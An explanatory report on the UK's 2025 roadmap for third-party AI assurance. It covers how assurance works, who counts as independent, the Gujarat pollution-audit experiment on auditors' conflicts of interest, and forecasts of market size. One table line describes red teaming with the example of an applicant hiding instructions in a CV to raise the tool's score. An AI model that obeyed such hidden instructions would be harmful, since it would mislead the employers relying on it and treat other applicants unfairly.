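# The UK government's roadmap for trusted third-party AI assurance

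## What the roadmap is and what AI assurance means

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* is a policy paper on how to build a market of independent firms that check AI systems. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), then the ministry responsible for AI policy, published it on 3 September 2025. AI assurance, the service these firms sell, means measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. DSIT uses "third-party provider" to mean a firm that neither develops nor uses the system.

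The UK government classes the roadmap as a "policy paper", a statement of what ministers intend to do. It creates no legal duties and does not require companies to have their AI checked or to open their systems to a checker. The code of ethics that DSIT proposed for the people who do the checking is also voluntary. Companies that use AI must still obey equality law, data protection law and the rules of their sector, and they may buy assurance to help show that they do.

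The roadmap is industrial policy at least as much as safety policy. DSIT argues that organisations hold back from AI when they cannot tell whether it will work, and that credible checks give more of them the confidence to adopt it. In this argument, the checking also becomes an industry in its own right, which DSIT valued at about £1 billion a year. Outside firms matter because many users of AI lack the skills to check it themselves, and because the public cares as much about who does the checking as about how they do it.

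### What assurers do

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, where an auditor examines a company's books and tells shareholders whether they can rely on them. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) applies the idea to AI in three steps. An assessor first measures the system by gathering data on its performance and reading the documents on its design and management. The assessor then evaluates the findings against a benchmark, such as a technical standard or a regulator's guidance. Finally, the assessor communicates the result to the people who need it, in a report, a dashboard or, in the longer term, a certificate.

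*The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government body that advised on data and AI, explains why measurement alone would not be enough. It separates two problems. The information problem is obtaining reliable evidence about a system and judging it. The communication problem is getting that evidence to buyers in a form they can use. Officials call the goal "justified trust", meaning trust that matches how well the system really works. Without it, a recruiter can do harm by relying on a bad tool or miss the benefits of a good one.

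The table lists the main forms of assurance and the kind of question each could be used to answer about software that screens job applicants' CVs.

| Form | What the assessor does | A question about a CV-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Anticipates a system's wider effects, for example on equality, human rights, privacy or the environment | Which applicants could lose out if software does the first sift? |
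| Bias audit | Examines inputs and outputs for unfair differences between groups | Does the tool give disabled applicants lower scores? |
| Compliance audit | Reviews whether an organisation follows its own policies, regulations and the law | Does the employer handle applicants' data lawfully? |
| Red teaming | Attacks or tries to trick the system on purpose, to find its failures before anyone else does | Can an applicant raise a score by hiding instructions in a CV? |
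| Conformity assessment | Checks a product or system against set requirements, often with tests and before it goes on sale | Does the tool meet a published standard? |
| Formal verification | Uses mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies an exact requirement | Can anyone prove that changing the applicant's name never changes the score? |

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system or of the policies and processes around it. Of the two audits in the table, a bias audit examines how the system treats people, and a compliance audit examines whether the organisation follows the rules. Formal verification gives the most certain answers of any technique, but only to questions that can be stated exactly, and whether a tool is fair is not one of them. The 2024 guidance therefore tells organisations to combine techniques, and to use fewer where the risk is low.

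British businesses know some of these forms much better than others. For DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), researchers surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Nearly all were familiar with risk assessments (98%), performance testing (94%) and compliance audits (94%), which companies carry out whether or not they use AI. Fewer (62%) were familiar with bias audits, which look for unfair treatment of particular groups. Familiarity was 61% for conformity assessments and 35% for red teaming.

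### An employer and its CV-screening tool

Suppose a UK employer buys a tool that reads CVs and scores applicants. The supplier promises that the tool is accurate and unbiased. The employer wants to know whether it is accurate, fair and lawful, but has no data scientists to check. In AI policy, the supplier is called the developer and the employer is called the deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

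To check a tool's accuracy, the employer can start by asking the supplier for evidence. The UK government's guidance *Responsible AI in Recruitment* (2024) suggests asking what data the model was trained on, how well it performs for different groups in the UK, and what limitations the supplier knows about. In one of its examples, a supplier claims that its interview transcription tool is 97% accurate for native English speakers. The tool scores 95% in a test on recordings of native and non-native speakers. This is below the claim but above the 90% that the buyer expects of a human transcriber, so the buyer goes ahead.

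CV screening is harder to test than transcription because deciding who is a good candidate is a matter of judgement, and an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have done in the job. An assessor can check whether the tool agrees with experienced recruiters, but the recruiters may themselves be biased.

Bias audits usually assess fairness, and the government's guidance has two illustrative cases similar to this one. In the 2024 introduction, a company builds its own system to sift job candidates and hires an outside auditor. The auditor agrees the scope with staff, requests data and access to the system, and measures which candidates the system passes. The audit finds that the system favours people who live in a certain area. This can be serious even if the system is never given an applicant's ethnicity, because a home address may correlate with ethnicity, age or disability.

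The second case, from the recruitment guidance, is a system that scores CVs and cover letters. An audit by sex, ethnicity, age and disability suggests that disabled and neurodivergent applicants may do worse. The buyer adopts the system anyway, but sends anyone who declares a disability to a human reviewer, and the supplier agrees to repeat the audit every six months. This compromise is workable, but the software still scores applicants who prefer not to declare a disability. The guidance tries to reduce this problem by having the employer tell applicants about the AI and the option of human review.

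The example leaves open who ran the second audit, since the employer only asks the supplier for evidence of one. If the supplier audited its own product, the employer still has to take the supplier's word. A firm with no stake in the sale could provide better evidence.

Lawfulness depends partly on the tool and partly on how the employer uses it. Under the Equality Act 2010, employers must make reasonable adjustments for disabled applicants. The recruitment guidance, which describes the law as of March 2024, also says organisations should complete a data protection impact assessment before they deploy AI that uses personal data. A bias audit can supply evidence on these points but cannot settle them. For example, an audit that finds no gap between groups does not show whether the employer stores CVs lawfully. The guidance carries a warning that it is not legal advice. When a peer asked in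 March 2026 what guidance or rules prevent algorithmic bias in hiring, the minister Baroness Lloyd of Effra pointed to this guidance (Parallel Parliament, *Recruitment*, 2026).

### How the policy developed

The 2025 roadmap was the second of its kind. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation published the first in December 2021, under a Conservative government, and hoped for a "thriving and effective" assurance ecosystem within five years, by December 2026. The centre named six areas that needed work: demand for assurance, the market of providers, technical standards, professionalisation, regulation and independent research. Other industries professionalise assurance by accrediting firms or chartering professions to vouch for their checkers, but the centre thought it was too early to tell which approach would suit AI.

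The government then made assurance part of its wider approach to AI. A white paper of March 2023 set out five principles, including fairness and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them in their own sectors. The principles describe what an AI system should achieve, and assurance and technical standards were meant to help companies work out how to achieve it and demonstrate that they had. The government published the introduction to AI assurance in February 2024 and the recruitment guidance a month later.

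Labour took office in July 2024 and kept the policy going. Its market report of that November, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*, explains a good deal about the shape of the roadmap. DSIT sorted the market's troubles into three groups and gave each its own remedy:

- Demand was weak because companies understood neither the risks of AI nor what assurance could do about them. DSIT planned an online platform with guidance and a self-assessment tool.
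- The supply of independent assurance was thin and of uncertain quality. DSIT promised a roadmap for third-party assurance, along with joint research with the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models (now the AI Security Institute).
- Different countries and sectors used different terms for the same things. DSIT proposed a tool to translate between them.

The roadmap began as the remedy for the supply problem, one of three. This helps explain why demand and regulation, two of the six priorities listed in 2021, are not among the four barriers that the 2025 paper sets out to remove. The roadmap looks less lopsided when read alongside the other two strands of UK assurance policy. But better supply does little good if nobody buys assurance, and the roadmap offers no way to make anyone do so.

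DSIT had promised its *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025) by the end of 2024 but published it eight months late. In January 2025, ministers published the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, which the technology investor Matt Clifford had drawn up for them. Commitment 29 of the plan concerned support for AI assurance. When the roadmap came out, DSIT presented it in a written statement to Parliament that day as building on the plan's commitments. The department had also drawn on an economic analysis of the market, roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance providers, and research with the Alan Turing Institute into the skills that AI auditors need.

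### Four barriers and four actions

In the roadmap, DSIT identified four barriers that hold the market back: quality, skills, information access and innovation. Each has a matching action.

Quality comes first because buyers have little way of judging it. Our hypothetical employer could find a firm that offers bias audits, but would struggle to tell whether the audits were any good. DSIT noted that certificates in AI assurance exist, but that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body, issues them. DSIT also cited a study by the World Privacy Forum, a research group, as finding that as much as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. In its own report the previous November, DSIT had written more carefully that 38% of the tools the group assessed mentioned, recommended or incorporated such metrics. A tool can mention a poor metric without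 relying on it. The figure is a reason for concern, but it describes one group's selection of tools rather than the UK market, so it does not measure how much bad assurance British firms sell.

The deeper difficulty is with technical standards, the agreed methods that assessors measure against. The UK government wrote in the 2024 introduction that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". A year and a half later, DSIT acknowledged that standards for AI systems, and for the people who assure them, were still developing, so by the government's own test some of what the market sells as assurance is advice.

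To address the quality problem, DSIT chose a consortium of professional bodies and other organisations that would work towards an AI assurance profession, starting with the voluntary code of ethics. It had also considered certifying methods, such as a way of carrying out a bias audit, and accrediting the firms that do the work, but judged the market too immature to get the full benefit of either.

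The skills barrier is a shortage of people who combine technical knowledge of AI with knowledge of law, governance and standards. Providers told DSIT they struggled to find such people. Nobody had yet worked out exactly which mix of skills the job requires, so the second action was for the consortium to help write a skills and competencies framework, which could later form the basis of a professional qualification.

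Assurers need information from the companies they examine. An auditor of the CV tool might need the training data, the model or the records of how the supplier manages it, and the supplier might refuse in order to protect trade secrets. A supplier might also hand over more than the job requires, which puts security and privacy at risk. DSIT gave the consortium a third task, to map what information each type of assurance needs, as groundwork for guidelines on sharing it. DSIT left the guidelines, and any decision on how to get companies to follow them, for later.

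The last barrier, innovation, arises because AI changes faster than the methods for testing it. DSIT saw too few places where developers and outside experts could do research together, and weak commercial incentives to fund that research. It responded with an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund. According to ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future*, the fund includes a new Centre for AI Measurement, which has £10.5 million of government money. In the roadmap, DSIT said the fund was for tools that address the risks of highly capable AI systems, but in the statement to Parliament it said the fund would focus on the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy. The two aims overlap, but a better test for an ordinary CV-screening product would fit the second more easily than the first.

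Three of the four actions rely on the consortium, so the policy depends heavily on one body. DSIT launched the consortium, led by BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT, in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government launches AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium*.

DSIT also put the certification of AI products out of scope. If every action in the roadmap succeeds, the employer will be able to find an assurer who has recognised skills, follows a code of ethics and knows what information to ask for. But it will not find an official mark on the CV tool itself showing that the tool is safe to buy. DSIT said its approach would complement a product certification regime "should a regime emerge", but it did not promise to create one.

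### After the change of government

Keir Starmer's government restated the commitments in January 2026 in a progress report on the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026). Andy Burnham replaced Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved DSIT, as The Straits Times reported in *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*.

The department's work went in several directions. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute all moved to the Cabinet Office. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, and with them, by the account in Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, AI regulation. The Cabinet Office did not say who would take over AI assurance. One could make a case for either department, since assurance is a matter of AI strategy and also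 of growing an industry. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, holds a post in both, as Raconteur noted in *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*

It is unclear whether the new government still supports the roadmap. By late November 2026, the roadmap's page on the government's website carried a notice that it dates from the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. Such notices show which ministers made a policy, but do not mean that later ministers have dropped it. No replacement had appeared by then.

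There is some reason to expect the policy to continue. It had already survived a change of government from one party to another. Narayan was AI minister when the consortium began work, and at the launch called assurance "a massive part" of the effort to put AI to use. On 1 December 2026 the trade association techUK, announcing its *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, wrote that delivery of the roadmap was "well underway". That is useful evidence that work continues, but techUK cannot speak for ministers and is an interested party. Its *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* describes the association as a delivery partner, and it leads the consortium's industry advisory group.

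Prime Minister Burnham has also called for independent checks on AI, but of a different kind from those in the roadmap. At the end of November he called for an international agreement under which, among other things, independent experts could check that developers are managing the risks of their models. The government's account of the speech, 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is about the most advanced AI systems and the danger of losing control of them. It offers developers the services of the AI Security Institute, a public body, and does not mention the roadmap or the commercial market the roadmap is meant to build. In October Narayan had announced that the government was examining stronger legal protections against AI risks, as reported in WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). A legal requirement for independent checks would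 greatly change the prospects of a voluntary scheme, but Narayan announced only an examination, not a bill. The consortium's first-year tasks are due in mid-2027.

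## Who counts as an independent third party

The UK government counts a firm as a third party if it neither develops nor deploys the AI system it assesses, regardless of who hires it. Some researchers classify firms mainly by who hires them, and by their definition much of the market that ministers hope to build would consist of second parties.

### Three degrees of independence

Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), in *Going pro?*, sort assurance by the relationship between the assessor and the company under assessment. They wrote for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Their definitions are:

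- **First-party:** a company assesses its own products or practices.
- **Second-party:** an outside assessor works under a contract with the company it assesses.
- **Third-party:** outside reviewers have no contractual relationship with that company. A government might appoint them, for example.

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, credits this way of classifying algorithm audits to the researchers Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini. Groves and colleagues concede that the line between second-party and third-party audits may not be clear in practice, and that people sometimes call either one an "independent audit".

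Assurance firms sell their services, often to the company whose system they examine. The UK government assumes this in the roadmap when it discusses the information that assurance providers need from "their customers". A firm hired by the company it examines is a second party under the contract test, even if the firm is honest.

The official usage has a precedent in ISO/IEC 17000, the international standard for the vocabulary of testing and certification, which also defines a third party without mentioning payment. Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) gives the 2004 wording, under which a third party is independent of the provider of the object being assessed and of any user's interest in it. A second party has a user's interest, and the examples in Electropedia's *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013) include purchasers and organisations that represent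 them. A note in the standard, reproduced in AKIT's *second-party conformity assessment activity*, distinguishes these labels from the legal parties to a contract. Other standards set detailed criteria for independence, and the next edition of ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020) added definitions of "impartiality" and "independence".

Some researchers use a looser definition still. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this could include a colleague from another department, but the paper contrasts its approach with internal checks, and the term evidently refers to outsiders. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes such colleagues. In its proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable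 AI models, an internal audit department is not independent enough, even if it is separate from the product team.

### The CV tool with three payers

Suppose an outside firm audits a CV-screening tool for bias. The work is the same in every case, and only the payer changes.

| Who hires and pays the firm | Roadmap: neither develops nor deploys the tool | Contract test: no contract with the assessed company | ISO/IEC 17000: no provider's or user's interest |
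|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier | Third party | Second party | Third party |
| The employer | Third party | Third party if the audit covers only the supplier's product; second party if it covers the employer's use of it | Probably second party, because the firm acts for a purchaser |
| A regulator | Third party | Third party | Third party |

All three definitions give the same result when the regulator pays. For the other two payers, the contract test and the ISO standard can give opposite results. The roadmap's definition gives the same result whoever pays, so an employer who reads "third-party audit" in a sales brochure can't tell from that term who commissioned the audit.

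The payers want different things from the audit. The supplier wants a clean report to show to customers. An employer that has not yet bought the tool wants to hear about its faults, but after a year of using it may be less keen, because a finding of bias could help rejected applicants bring a claim. The applicants have the most direct interest in a fair result, but they do not hire the auditor. A regulator has no sales to lose, though it may lack the money or expertise to commission a good audit.

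The great advantage of a contract with the supplier is that it gives the auditor access. Once confidentiality terms are agreed, the supplier can hand over training data and test results. A firm working only for the employer may be able to do little more than feed CVs into the tool and compare the scores. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes this as a general trade-off, in which each approach to assessment gives up some access for credibility or some credibility for access. An auditor appointed under a legal power to demand information could have both, but the roadmap creates no such power.

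### Whether independent checks are more credible

Set out as premises, the government's case for third-party assurance runs as follows:

1. An independent check is more credible than a company's check of its own system.
2. Credible checks make people and organisations more confident in AI.
3. Organisations that are more confident adopt more AI, which helps the economy grow.

The later premises are about how buyers behave. The one about credibility is about how assessors behave, and it can stand or fall separately.

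"Credible" can mean that people believe a report, or that they have good reason to believe it. Buyers might trust a report because an outsider signed it, even though the outsider was lenient with its client. Confidence and adoption could then rise as the government predicts, without any better grounds for trusting AI. Since the official aim is justified trust, the premise that independent checks are more credible has to mean that they are more accurate, or at least done more honestly.

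There are good reasons to doubt self-assessment. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The American aviation regulator had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator's interests, and in internal surveys 39% of them perceived "undue pressure" from management. However, Groves and colleagues point out that internal teams know the system and can trace a risk back to a choice made in development. An outside team has more freedom to disagree, though it knows less about the system.

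An assessor has less of that freedom when the company it assesses chooses and pays it. The company can pick the firm with the most lenient reputation. A firm that reports serious faults risks losing next year's contract, and other clients may hear that it is strict. Price competition adds to the problem by rewarding firms that skimp on tests the client never wanted. These pressures can bias an assessment without a bribe or even a conscious decision. The value of a reputation for rigour should counteract them, but only if the people who rely on reports can tell rigorous ones from lax ones, and buyers of AI assurance mostly cannot.

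### The Gujarat experiment

Some of the best evidence on the effects of this conflict of interest comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to commission a yearly audit. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The plant chose and paid the auditor.

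The formal safeguards were strict. Auditors worked in teams of four with relevant degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certificate. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the economists that the system produced unreliable information. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the economists estimated that a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study. At those prices, some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

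The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. By random selection, 240 stayed under the old rules and 233 moved to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The economists call these visits back-checks.
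- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned more (52,500 rupees) and the least accurate earned less (35,000).

Towards the end, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, so the economists could compare the auditors' reports with what a second team found at the same plants.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of plants over the limit, while the back-checks found 59% over. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, a range that makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean. The back-checks found 19% of plants in that range.

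Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more violations at plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. The drop therefore can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest auditors. Some misreporting continued. Auditors in the new system placed 39% of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

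Plants in the new system then polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. J-PAL, the economists' research network, puts the cut at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the cut came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, mainly for extreme violations, so only the worst polluters had much to fear from an accurate report.

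The economists tested the four parts as a package and cannot say how much each contributed, though there are hints about two of them. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. In a finding the economists call tentative, auditors working under the old rules became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their plants. This suggests that back-checks may help even when the client still hires the auditor.

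Gujarat changed its rules in 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random across the state, but according to J-PAL the plants still pay for the audits, at a fixed cost. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* likewise describes random allocation and a predetermined fee. Plants can no longer choose their auditor or negotiate the fee, which may remove most of the conflict of interest. This system differs slightly from the one the experiment tested, so the 80% figure may not apply to it.

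### How far the result carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that the core problem exists in every third-party audit market, but they also warn that their findings may not hold in other sectors. Both points seem right. A supplier of CV software that chooses its own auditor has the same reason as a textile mill to prefer a lenient one. But the 29% figure comes from factories in Gujarat under a system that nobody trusted, so it can't be used to estimate how often British bias audits are wrong.

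The law required plants in Gujarat to submit an audit or risk closure, and the regulator read the results and sometimes acted on them. But British companies can decline to buy AI assurance. If a voluntary scheme assigned strict auditors at random, the suppliers with the most to hide could stay out. Random assignment therefore needs someone with the authority to impose it, or a large customer that makes it a condition of sale.

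AI audits are also harder to verify. A second team can measure the same chimney ten days later. Similarly, a second auditor could run the same CVs through the same version of a screening tool and compare the scores for men and women, so that part of a bias audit would be fairly easy to back-check. But suppliers update their software, and Brundage and colleagues note that small differences in method or model version can produce substantially different results, so two honest auditors may disagree. Back-checks are even less useful for questions of judgement, such as whether a company's oversight of its AI is adequate.

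The old Gujarat system is an awkward precedent for the roadmap, whose main action is to develop a profession. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and certified and could be disbarred, yet they misreported on a large scale. The regulator barely enforced its rules because it thought the reports too poor to be worth more than a cursory review, which may partly explain the misreporting. But the UK's planned code of ethics is voluntary, so it would be even weaker. Training helps auditors who want to find the truth but lack the skill, though it does little about those who know the truth and would lose a client by reporting it.

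### Who else could pay

Brundage and colleagues devote an appendix to alternatives to payment by the assessed company. Their subject is the handful of companies at the frontier of AI, whose outside assessors live on a mixture of philanthropy and payments from those companies. The options could in principle apply to more ordinary products, though each would meet its own difficulties with a CV tool:

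- **Insurers.** An insurer that covers the harm an AI system does will lose money if an audit is too generous, so it has a financial reason to want an accurate one. Some insurers exclude AI from their policies altogether, however. An insurer also cares only about harm that leads to claims, and an applicant who never learns why the software rejected her will not make one.
- **A pool run by a regulator.** The regulator pays auditors from a common fund. This is the closest to the Gujarat experiment, and it would need a regulator with the remit and money to run it.
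- **Business customers.** Companies that use the system in high-stakes or regulated sectors pay for the audit. They want to know about faults, at least before they buy, but each would rather read a report that somebody else had paid for.
- **An industry levy.** Companies contribute to a fund that an industry body or independent organisation administers. Even a small levy could pay for many more audits. If the industry controls the body, though, it may come to favour undemanding auditors.

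A scheme could also combine several of these. Brundage and colleagues think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they don't recommend any single payment model because there is little evidence on how well any of them works. They call for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, and two are from the AI Underwriting Company, so they have interests of their own in this question.

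Brundage and colleagues propose several rules for as long as clients pay their auditors. The fee should not depend on the audit's result. Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit, and people who move between an auditor and a client should wait out a cooling-off period. No single client should provide a large part of an audit firm's income. Other professions often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees, which would be hard for auditors of frontier AI companies to meet because they have so few potential clients. A firm that audits recruitment software could probably meet it more easily, since it can serve many suppliers and employers.

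Even if a charity paid for the whole assessment, the assessor would still depend on the company for access. Frontier developers take part in outside testing voluntarily, so assessors who publish something embarrassing may worry about whether they will get access to the next model. The contract test is therefore an incomplete measure of independence, because an assessor with no contract may still need the company's goodwill.

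### The reply from financial audit

One objection is that companies also choose and pay their own financial auditors, and investors rely on the audited accounts when investing very large sums. If client-paid audit works well enough for company accounts, it might also work for CV software.

The reply has some force. An auditor that approves false accounts may face lawsuits, and in the United States the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, set up after the Enron scandal, inspects auditors' work and can punish them. The fee from one client is then worth less than what the auditor stands to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that a market with a few large firms, each with a reputation to protect, gives better incentives than the crowded market in Gujarat. They add that a financial auditor has to spend time learning a client's books, so assigning a new one every year could do more harm than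 good. The same is probably true for auditors of complicated AI systems.

Finance also shows the risks when these supports are weak. Arthur Andersen, which audited the energy company Enron before its collapse, earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to Brundage and colleagues. This gave it a strong financial incentive to keep Enron happy, and it audited some work it had helped to design. American law then restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to audit clients and created the oversight board. The board's inspectors have since repeatedly raised concerns about careless auditing and box-ticking. Even good financial audits offer only reasonable assurance and have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud.

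So client payment is tolerable in finance because other institutions counteract its influence, though imperfectly. Writers who model AI auditing on finance tend to want those institutions too. In *AI Auditing*, Farley and Lansang (2025) draw on financial auditing to argue that governments should require audits by professional auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

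Under the roadmap, clients pay their auditors, as in this model, but audits aren't compulsory and no body inspects the auditors' work. UKAS does assess impartiality when it accredits a firm, which could provide some of the missing oversight, but the government has put off wider use of accreditation. Publishing the terms of an audit would be cheaper, and Brundage and colleagues suggest it may improve the audit's quality when the client is paying. For the CV tool, the audit report could state who chose the firm, who paid it, and whether the supplier could have stopped publication.

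## How big the assurance market is and how its growth was forecast

The UK government estimates that the country's AI assurance market is worth £1.01 billion a year. That figure includes companies that develop or use AI as well as independent auditors. The government acknowledged in the roadmap that third-party firms are a fairly small part of the market, but did not estimate their share.

DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the market. Frontier's *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK’s AI assurance market* summarises the results, and DSIT published the full study in November 2024 as an annex to *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*.

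### Who counts as a supplier

Frontier estimated that 524 firms supply AI assurance in the UK. DSIT divides their products into two groups. One is advice, training and help with procedures, and the other is technical tools for assessing AI systems. The count can therefore include both a firm that teaches managers about AI risk and one that audits CV software for bias. It excludes charities, universities and research institutes because they don't provide commercial services.

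| Type of supplier | Firms | Share of all suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

Developers and in-house adopters make up almost half the list. A developer can be a third party when it checks another company's system, but the total seems to include at least some companies that check their own systems.

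The £1.01 billion is gross value added (GVA), the value of what a firm produces minus the goods and services it uses up. If an auditor bills £1 million and spends £300,000 on software, computing and subcontractors, its GVA is £700,000. Wages are not subtracted. GVA is therefore normally lower than turnover, and the two are easy to confuse when comparing market forecasts.

The specialised companies produce about £360 million of the total. The other £650 million or so comes from firms that mainly do something else, and it is much harder to measure because a developer's accounts don't normally list assurance separately. Someone has to judge how much of the business to count. DSIT's main report gives the totals but doesn't show how they were calculated.

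The firms are also hard to find because AI has no code of its own in the official industry classification. Frontier faced a similar problem when it measured the market for checking data quality. According to the Open Data Institute's *Data assurance market*, Frontier used software that read more than two million business websites, along with news, social media and company records. If it did something similar for AI assurance, its count depends partly on how companies advertise themselves.

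The 524 suppliers employ an estimated 12,572 people, or about £80,000 of GVA per job. The headcount is less precise than it looks. DSIT could only estimate that between 47% and 69% of suppliers are based in London. It also attributes 96% of the jobs to specialised companies and AI developers, which leaves about 500 jobs for the other 215 firms. That is just over two each, which is surprisingly few if the diversified group includes large consultancies.

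DSIT also found that the UK market is larger relative to the size of the economy than those of the United States, Germany and France, though not necessarily larger in pounds.

### Seventeen, 84 and 161 firms

DSIT presents the 84 specialised companies as evidence of rapid growth, because its earlier *Artificial Intelligence Sector Study* (2023) found only 17, with a combined revenue of just over £34 million. A different team, led by the research firm Perspective Economics, carried out the earlier study.

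Frontier probably used a broader definition of a specialist than the other study did. If both had counted the same kind of company, the specialists' revenue would have grown more than tenfold in about two years, since a GVA of £360 million requires at least roughly that much revenue. But Frontier's forecast implies that the whole market was growing at about 18.5% a year, so it would have been worth around £720 million two years earlier. At most about £34 million of that could have come from the specialists. The other suppliers' contribution would therefore have had to fall from at least £685 million to £650 million while the specialists' grew, which is possible but less likely.

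When the Perspective Economics team repeated its study a year later, it used new classification software and replaced the category "ethics, trust and fairness" with "AI assurance". The team warned in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2023* (2024) that its detailed breakdowns might not be comparable with the previous year's. Figures from two different consultancies are presumably even less comparable.

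The £360 million is also high given that DSIT describes the specialists as mostly microbusinesses and other small or medium-sized firms. In the 2023 sector study, medium-sized AI companies produced 20p of GVA for each pound of revenue, and small ones had negative GVA because they spent heavily on research. Assurance companies may produce more GVA per pound, since much of their work resembles consultancy, where the main cost is wages. A few larger specialists could also account for most of the total.

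The roadmap cites the UK government's November 2024 analysis for an estimate of 161 "UK-based assurance firms", but the main report of that analysis doesn't include this number. The roadmap also uses the total of 524 suppliers, without explaining how the two figures relate. It may be that 161 of the 524 have their headquarters in the UK and the rest are foreign companies with operations there. That would make about 70% of suppliers foreign, whereas the DSIT sector study found that only 10% of AI companies in the UK had headquarters abroad. The 161 could also be a narrower category that includes the 84 specialists. Until DSIT explains the figure, it isn't good evidence that the market has grown or shrunk.

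DSIT commissioned Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, which identified 66 firms that protect AI systems from attack, 14 of them specialists. Some of this work could easily count as assurance, so estimates of the assurance market's size depend heavily on how assurance is defined.

### Two forecasts for 2035

In November 2024, DSIT published a forecast that the market could reach £6.53 billion of GVA by 2035. Ten months later, the roadmap put the potential at over £18.8 billion. The annual growth rate that each forecast requires is

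growth rate = (GVA in 2035 ÷ £1.01 billion)^(1/11) − 1

where 11 is the number of years from 2024 to 2035.

| | November 2024 forecast | Roadmap forecast |
|---|---|---|
| GVA in 2035 | £6.53 billion | £18.8 billion |
| Main condition | Growth continues at a similar rate to the last five years | Barriers to widespread AI adoption fall |
| Growth per year from 2024 | 18.5% | 30.5% |
| Time for the market to double | 4.1 years | 2.6 years |
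| Jobs in 2035 at the 2024 GVA per job | 81,000 | 234,000 |

The starting date is slightly uncertain. Imperial College London dates Frontier's study to May 2024, so the company accounts behind it probably cover 2023 or earlier. Counting from 2023 would lower the growth rates to about 17% and 28%. Neither the main report nor the roadmap says whether the forecasts allow for inflation, which could account for a few percentage points of growth a year.

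The smaller forecast, £6.53 billion, extends the market's existing growth trend. Frontier Economics expects the market to reach that size even if many of the current barriers persist, so in its analysis only growth above that level could be attributed to government policy. In his foreword to DSIT's report, the minister Peter Kyle wrote that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken", which could be misread as crediting policy with the whole increase. The trend is a weak basis for the forecast, which uses five years of growth in a young market to predict the next eleven.

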